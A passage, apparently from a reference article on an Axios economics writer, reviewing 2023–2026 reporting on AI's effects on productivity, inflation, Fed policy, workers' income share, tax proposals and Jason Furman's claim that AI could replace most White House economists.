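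She gave the example of a company that makes more than 100,000 products, including tiny screws. Its copywriters had a long backlog of descriptions to write for the less popular ones. An AI program took over the backlog, so the copywriters could spend their time working with the sales staff. The example shows AI both replacing one task and freeing people for better ones, but it is weaker evidence of a large gain. The company had long left those descriptions unwritten, presumably because they weren't worth much.

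Axios gave Williams's doubt a single sentence near the end. Daly was talking mostly about how soon the gains would come, and Williams about whether they would be any bigger than usual, so they weren't quite disagreeing. A steep curve could bring a gain of ordinary size earlier.

### Investment without hiring

By the fall of 2025, AI was clearly visible in the economic data as spending rather than productivity. In the September 19 edition of Macro, Axios (2025) reported that investment in information processing equipment and software had added more to economic growth in the first half of the year than consumer spending had. Employers had added only 27,000 jobs a month between May and August, compared with 168,000 a month the year before. In a survey of big-company chief executives, 38 percent planned to cut jobs within six months, while 89 percent expected their capital spending to hold steady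 or rise.

According to the newsletter, these facts don't conflict. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, had written that building a data center takes a lot of people but running one takes relatively few. Companies can therefore invest heavily in AI, and stock prices can rise, without much hiring. This explanation is easier to believe than the claim that AI had caused the hiring slump, because it doesn't require AI to have replaced anybody. Fed chair Jerome Powell thought companies might be using AI in place of some new graduates, but he also said that job creation had slowed along with the whole economy. The investment figures also need some caution, because the United States imports much of this equipment, as Williams had pointed out about chips, and imports subtract from gross domestic product (GDP).

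The newsletter mainly warned about what would happen to workers if the investment paid off. Trade with China had raised average American incomes in the early 2000s but devastated many manufacturing towns, and moving workers into jobs in an AI economy could be just as painful.

A month later, Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) revisited the optimistic 2023 forecast and corrected its treatment of the 1990s as a straightforward case of productivity holding prices down. Trump administration officials had been citing the late 1990s as a model, but technology was not the only thing helping the economy in that decade. The baby boomers were reaching their peak working years, more women were taking jobs, and globalization was making imports cheaper. By 2025 the boomers were retiring, immigration was down and tariffs were raising import prices, so even a successful AI boom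 might leave inflation too high. On the problem for workers, Fed governor Christopher Waller said, "The disruptions come first; the benefits take time."

### The estimate after three years

The most careful check on the 2023 estimate so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the Fed's staff who did most of their analysis in June 2026. It finds that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and that its effects on the job market are small and mixed, with some signs of an impact on people early in their careers. Adoption is growing fast, but most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

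Productivity grew by about 2.4 percent a year over the three years before June 2026, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, the extra 0.9 points would be only about half of what the 2023 calculation implied. AI can't have caused all of it, because the pickup began before most companies had adopted AI. In Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), the economist Ernie Tedeschi attributes the higher output largely to heavier use of factories, servers and hotel rooms that companies already had.

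The forecast of lower inflation has been less accurate. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, that software prices have also risen, and that together these increases have raised overall inflation. Spending on AI has come before most of the extra supply, a sequence the 2023 article overlooked.

None of this refutes the 18 percent estimate, which was a ten-year total, and both Axios and Baily and colleagues had expected a slow start. Carollo and colleagues think large, lasting productivity effects are likely, with most of the transition still to come. They also see AI speeding up research, and cite its use in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. Faster research is the second effect described in the Brookings paper, and Axios left it out of its sum.

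But a slow start makes the ten-year version harder to achieve. If AI has added almost nothing in the first three years, it has to add about 2.4 points a year in the other seven. On top of the CBO's 1.5 percent, productivity would have to grow by nearly 4 percent a year, well above the pace of the 1990s boom. The twenty-year version that Baily and colleagues allowed for needs only about one extra point a year from here.

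## AI as a main subject of his coverage in 2026

In January 2026, Axios' *The 5 economic themes we're watching in 2026* put AI first, ahead of tax cuts, tariffs, the Fed's next leader and the midterm elections. It asked whether warnings about AI and jobs would start to come true, and whether productivity gains would start to show up in the data and not only in anecdotes. In October, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, told readers of Axios' Macro newsletter that they spent "a lot of time" on AI and productivity. The year's analyses of interest rates, taxes and an economists' statement on AI also ran in Macro, so their judgments are the newsletter's. Irwin has the sole byline on two October articles about whether AI can replace economists.

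### AI and interest rates

The February 27 edition of Macro examined what the AI boom should mean for the Fed (Axios, 2026). Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to lead the Fed, expected AI to raise productivity so much that the economy could grow fast without inflation. The reasoning is that companies set prices partly according to their labor cost per unit. If wages rise by 4 percent a year and output per hour by 1.5 percent, that cost rises by about 2.5 percent. If output per hour rises by 3 percent, the cost rises by only about 1 percent, and the Fed has less reason to slow the economy down. The newsletter concluded that rates could be lower than people would normally expect during such rapid growth, though not necessarily lower than they already were.

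But the same boom raises the neutral interest rate. Axios had argued this in 2023 based on household behavior, and the February edition added an argument based on investment. Companies want money to build data centers, and faster productivity growth makes other projects look more profitable too, so more borrowers compete for the same savings. If the neutral rate rose from 3 to 4 percent while the Fed held its own rate at 3.5 percent, its policy would go from slightly restraining the economy to stimulating it.

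Building data centers also pushes up some prices directly, because they need electricity, chips and construction workers that other businesses also want. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, had heard from employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that they couldn't hire anyone to install heating and air conditioning because data centers were taking all the workers. Central bankers often ignore a temporary rise in a few prices. According to the newsletter, that would be harder this time because inflation had been above the Fed's target for five straight years.

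The other half of the Fed's dual mandate is employment, and rate cuts might not restore jobs lost to AI. Rate cuts create jobs by getting people and companies to spend more, which helps if laid-off workers can fill the openings that follow. It helps much less if AI has replaced accountants and the openings are for air-conditioning technicians, because the extra spending then makes air conditioning more expensive while the accountants stay unemployed. Fed governor Lisa Cook had warned that week that the Fed might be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

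Macro concluded that it wasn't obvious whether AI called for higher or lower rates, or when. That seems a little too cautious, because the price increases had already begun and the big productivity gain was still a forecast. The rest of the year mostly supported the case for higher rates. In May, *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, noted that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest tech companies had for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. Later that month, according to Axios, Mary Daly told Irwin that the productivity surge had come earlier than in the 1990s but was hard to link to AI investment.

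By November inflation was accelerating. Many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centers for rising prices and signaled support for more rate increases, possibly as soon as December. Warsh, by then chairman, opened a conference on AI and productivity at the San Francisco Fed on November 16. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in stock prices, but didn't mention inflation. He also suggested that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Irwin's colleague Brown covered the conference for Axios. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described major productivity gains, while the investor Marc Andreessen warned that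 regulation could limit them.

### Taxes and the workers' share

In February, Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* drew on the Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip to report that wages and benefits made up 51.4 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2025, down from 58 percent in 1980. Corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent over the same period. If workers still had their 1980 share, they would earn an extra $2 trillion a year, or about $12,000 each.

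Nearly all of that decline came before generative AI, and the article also attributed it to robots, weaker unions and foreign outsourcing. It acknowledged that a smaller share of a larger total can still leave people better off, and that median household income was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984 after inflation. That is only about 0.8 percent a year, though. The article raised the concern that AI could do to office workers what robots had done to factory workers.

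A falling share for workers is also a problem for the government, which raises much of its money by taxing wages. OpenAI made this argument in "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age," a 13-page paper that Axios (2026) analyzed in the April 7 edition of Macro. If machines take over much of the work, income moves from employees to the owners of capital, and programs such as Social Security lose the wage taxes that fund them. OpenAI suggested higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and possibly taxes on automated labor. It also proposed a national wealth fund and a stronger safety net.

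The Macro newsletter compared OpenAI's ideas with existing tax policy. Since Ronald Reagan's presidency, conservatives have tried to cut taxes on capital to encourage investment and growth. The top rate is 20 percent on capital gains and 37 percent on wages, and the 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. OpenAI would reverse this approach for a world in which productivity was growing uncomfortably fast. Macro called many of the ideas "distinctly Sanders-coded," after Senator Bernie Sanders, who had become perhaps the AI industry's main opponent in Congress. It judged them politically implausible unless AI caused enough disruption to break up the existing party coalitions.

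The newsletter cited the 2008 bank bailout and the 2020 pandemic relief as evidence that Congress can move quickly in an emergency. These are weak precedents for a change in the tax system. Both were responses to a sudden collapse and mainly handed out money, whereas OpenAI's plan would permanently take money from people with a lot of political influence. AI might also eliminate jobs one occupation at a time over many years, without ever causing an emergency that made Congress feel it had to act. The tax on automated labor would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which software counts, and even a spreadsheet does work that clerks used to do.

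### "We Must Act Now"

In July, Brynjolfsson and other economists published a statement with that title. It warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called for action to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society." More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed by July 15, when Axios (2026) covered the statement in Macro.

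According to the newsletter, the organizers won such broad support by keeping the text short and vague. The signatures support this explanation, since Acemoglu, who had forecast only a tiny gain in productivity, signed the same statement as the much more optimistic Brynjolfsson. Both could agree that policymakers should act, even though they expected different things to happen.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing." He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. When he quoted the statement, he left out its first request, which was to understand the economics of very powerful AI. But the statement asked for understanding and new institutions at the same time, so his complaint about acting before understanding is still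 partly fair.

Acemoglu answered critics of the idea by arguing that AI already has a direction. In his view, companies that pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) are trying to displace humans from meaningful work, and governments need to redirect them. This is a good reply to the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but it leaves open how officials would tell in advance whether a system will help workers or replace them, since the same program can do both. Macro didn't side with either man and ended with the question of whether people could enjoy AI's benefits while policymakers worked to prevent the harm.

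### Twenty economists or an AI

Jason Furman also signed the statement. He led the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House economists who advise the president, from 2013 to early 2017, and now helps teach Harvard's introductory economics course. On October 23 he launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis. Irwin (2026) reported in *AI economic research is getting really good* that Furman had built it in his spare time with a little help from research assistants and a lot from Anthropic's Claude. One tool rates speeches by Fed officials by whether they favor higher or lower interest rates. Others email summaries of new research and data.

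Irwin concluded that AI had become "shockingly good" at much of what economists produce. He wrote that nothing on the site was especially new, but that most economic analysis isn't new either, and that a site like this used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman had also posted economics papers that AI wrote from short prompts. Irwin thought they wouldn't get a young economist tenure but were remarkably competent for the effort involved. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), a podcast from the Technology Policy Institute, Furman described asking his system one question about Britain's minimum wage. It chose the data, ran the analysis, wrote 90 pages and sent them to its own AI referees in about three hours, while he taught a class and had lunch.

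Furman then told Irwin that if he were running the CEA again and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems." He said he would still need people for meetings, the press and Congress, but that this had been the smaller part of the work. Many economists disliked the remark, and Irwin collected their replies three days later in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026).

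Furman defended himself on November 1 with an essay on his site, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). Some accounts said he had softened his position, but he went further on staff numbers. The CEA had about 35 people when he ran it, and he claimed that about ten people with AI could now do most of the same work. His best evidence was his own first job there, under President Clinton, when he wrote short memos on economic data and helped with reports and speeches. He thought AI could do 95 percent of that job under the direction of senior economists. The other 5 percent was looking after the chairman, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips.

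None of the economists Irwin quoted denied that AI could do much of this analysis. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA's staff in Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools at two federal offices. He said the tools made research better and faster, which increased demand for his offices' work, so they needed more economists. Irwin connected this to the Jevons paradox, in which a labor-saving tool increases demand for the labor it saves.

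Whether that happens depends on how much extra work people want. If ten people can do what 35 did, each is about three and a half times as productive, and the CEA would need a larger staff only if the White House wanted more than three and a half times as much analysis. A large department with many programs to evaluate might want that, but the CEA's most important reader is the president, who has no more time to read than before. Mulligan's experience is evidence against assuming that AI must reduce employment, but it may not apply to the CEA.

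Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, was more concerned with advice. When new inflation or jobs figures come out, he wrote, White House officials want to know how markets will react, but they care more about how the figures fit the administration's agenda or the president's trip to Iowa that day. Advising them on this requires understanding the people in the room, which he suspected AI would always do badly. Furman agreed that AI can't attend the meetings. He thought AI mostly threatened senior CEA economists more than junior staff at the National Economic Council, the White House office that manages economic policymaking, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions.

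Furman and Bernstein disagree about whether analysis and advice can be separated. Furman imagines a few experienced people who go to the meetings and then tell the AI what to write. Bernstein thinks the person who writes the memo needs to have heard the conversation. He is probably right about some memos, but a senior adviser can pass on a lot of context, and ten people can cover many meetings. His objection shows that an office of one person and an AI would fail, but not that the office needs 35 people.

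Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist who worked for Furman at the CEA, made a stronger argument in a Bloomberg Opinion column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026). Sahm thinks Furman put the CEA's tasks ahead of its mission, and that the most important part of the mission is stopping bad ideas. She cites the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who said the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo at the CEA in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. The chair is a political appointee, but many staff economists are on leave from universities or on loan from the Fed, so they have less to lose by saying no and, in her experience, do so more often.

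Sahm also argues that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas. This argument is less convincing, because a model can list objections to a plan when asked, and Furman's system already reviews its own papers. But the person who wants the plan may be the one instructing the model, and can leave the objections out of the final memo. A professor on leave can object without being asked and can return to her university if nobody listens. The CEA may also need more people who can judge evidence as studies become easier to produce. Scott Wallsten, who hosted Furman's podcast interview, asked how Congress and government agencies would decide which studies to believe if every side could produce competent ones overnight.

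In another of Sahm's examples, President Obama had read that nearly half of Americans couldn't find $400 for an emergency without borrowing or selling something, and he wanted to know why this was still true in the seventh year of a recovery. The staff searched every data set they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm says AI would have made the data work faster but wouldn't have written a better answer, because nobody had one. That doesn't quite follow, since AI can sometimes solve problems that people haven't. But the project also changed Sahm, who kept working on the question and a few years later ran the Fed survey that the $400 figure came from.

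Furman's critics have their best case on the question of where future experts will come from, which worries him too. In a post that Irwin quoted, Sahm listed what members of Furman's staff did next, including founding the Yale Budget Lab and running economic policy at the Treasury. "No model does that," she wrote. Some of them would surely have succeeded anyway, because the CEA hires very talented people. But Furman writes that he wouldn't be the person he is without his first job there and the guidance of Stiglitz and Janet Yellen.

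A CEA chair has little reason to take this into account when choosing between staff and AI. Furman held the job for less than four years, while a junior economist may take 15 to become a senior official, usually somewhere else. The chair trains the economist, but others get most of the benefit. So Furman could be right about what he would choose, and the government could still be wrong to let chairs choose that way. His remark would then also be consistent with the statement he signed in July calling for institutions to steer AI toward helping people, presumably because employers acting on their own might not.

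Irwin noted that senior people in consulting and investment banking had often raised the same problem. Anna Wong, chief U.S. economist at Bloomberg, found it "very, very empowering" that a senior person with an idea no longer had to depend on anyone. But she also speculated that if too few young people become experts, AI may eventually produce the ideas instead, and called that a disaster waiting to happen.

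### Newsrooms and oversight

Irwin included "humble newsroom economics teams" among those whose work AI could now do, and said he found the questions this raised "unnerving." He joked that Furman's emailed notes might lack the human touch of the better newsletters but were accurate, efficient and free. One reason he might worry is that the same edition of Macro included the kind of note that Econvitals produces automatically. Its second item reported that the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was 48 in October, almost unchanged from September, and explained which parts had moved.

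Other parts of the job look safer. Furman made his remark about the 20 economists in a conversation with Irwin, and Daly spoke to him at a conference. In July, Macro interpreted a comment by Warsh as a sign that he wasn't about to raise rates. Warsh made it near the end of a three-hour hearing, when he was probably tired and more likely to depart from his prepared points. A program that rates speeches might flag the comment but could easily fail to account for its timing. However, Irwin's follow-up article on October 26 consisted mostly of public posts from X and Substack, which AI could also have collected. In 2019, he advised workers to help automate their own jobs. Furman has more or less done that, though it is easier for a Harvard professor than for someone who mainly produces summaries.

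Irwin also wrote that AI's abilities in economic research had "far outpaced our understanding of how best to deploy and oversee it," referring to analysis and expertise. His two October articles and the Macro editions on interest rates, OpenAI's proposals and the economists' statement do not discuss whether people could lose control of AI, a subject other Axios journalists cover. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), published on November 24, included Madison Mills's reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources thought the problem could significantly slow the AI boom. A slowdown would also change the outlook for investment, prices and productivity, which Irwin does cover.
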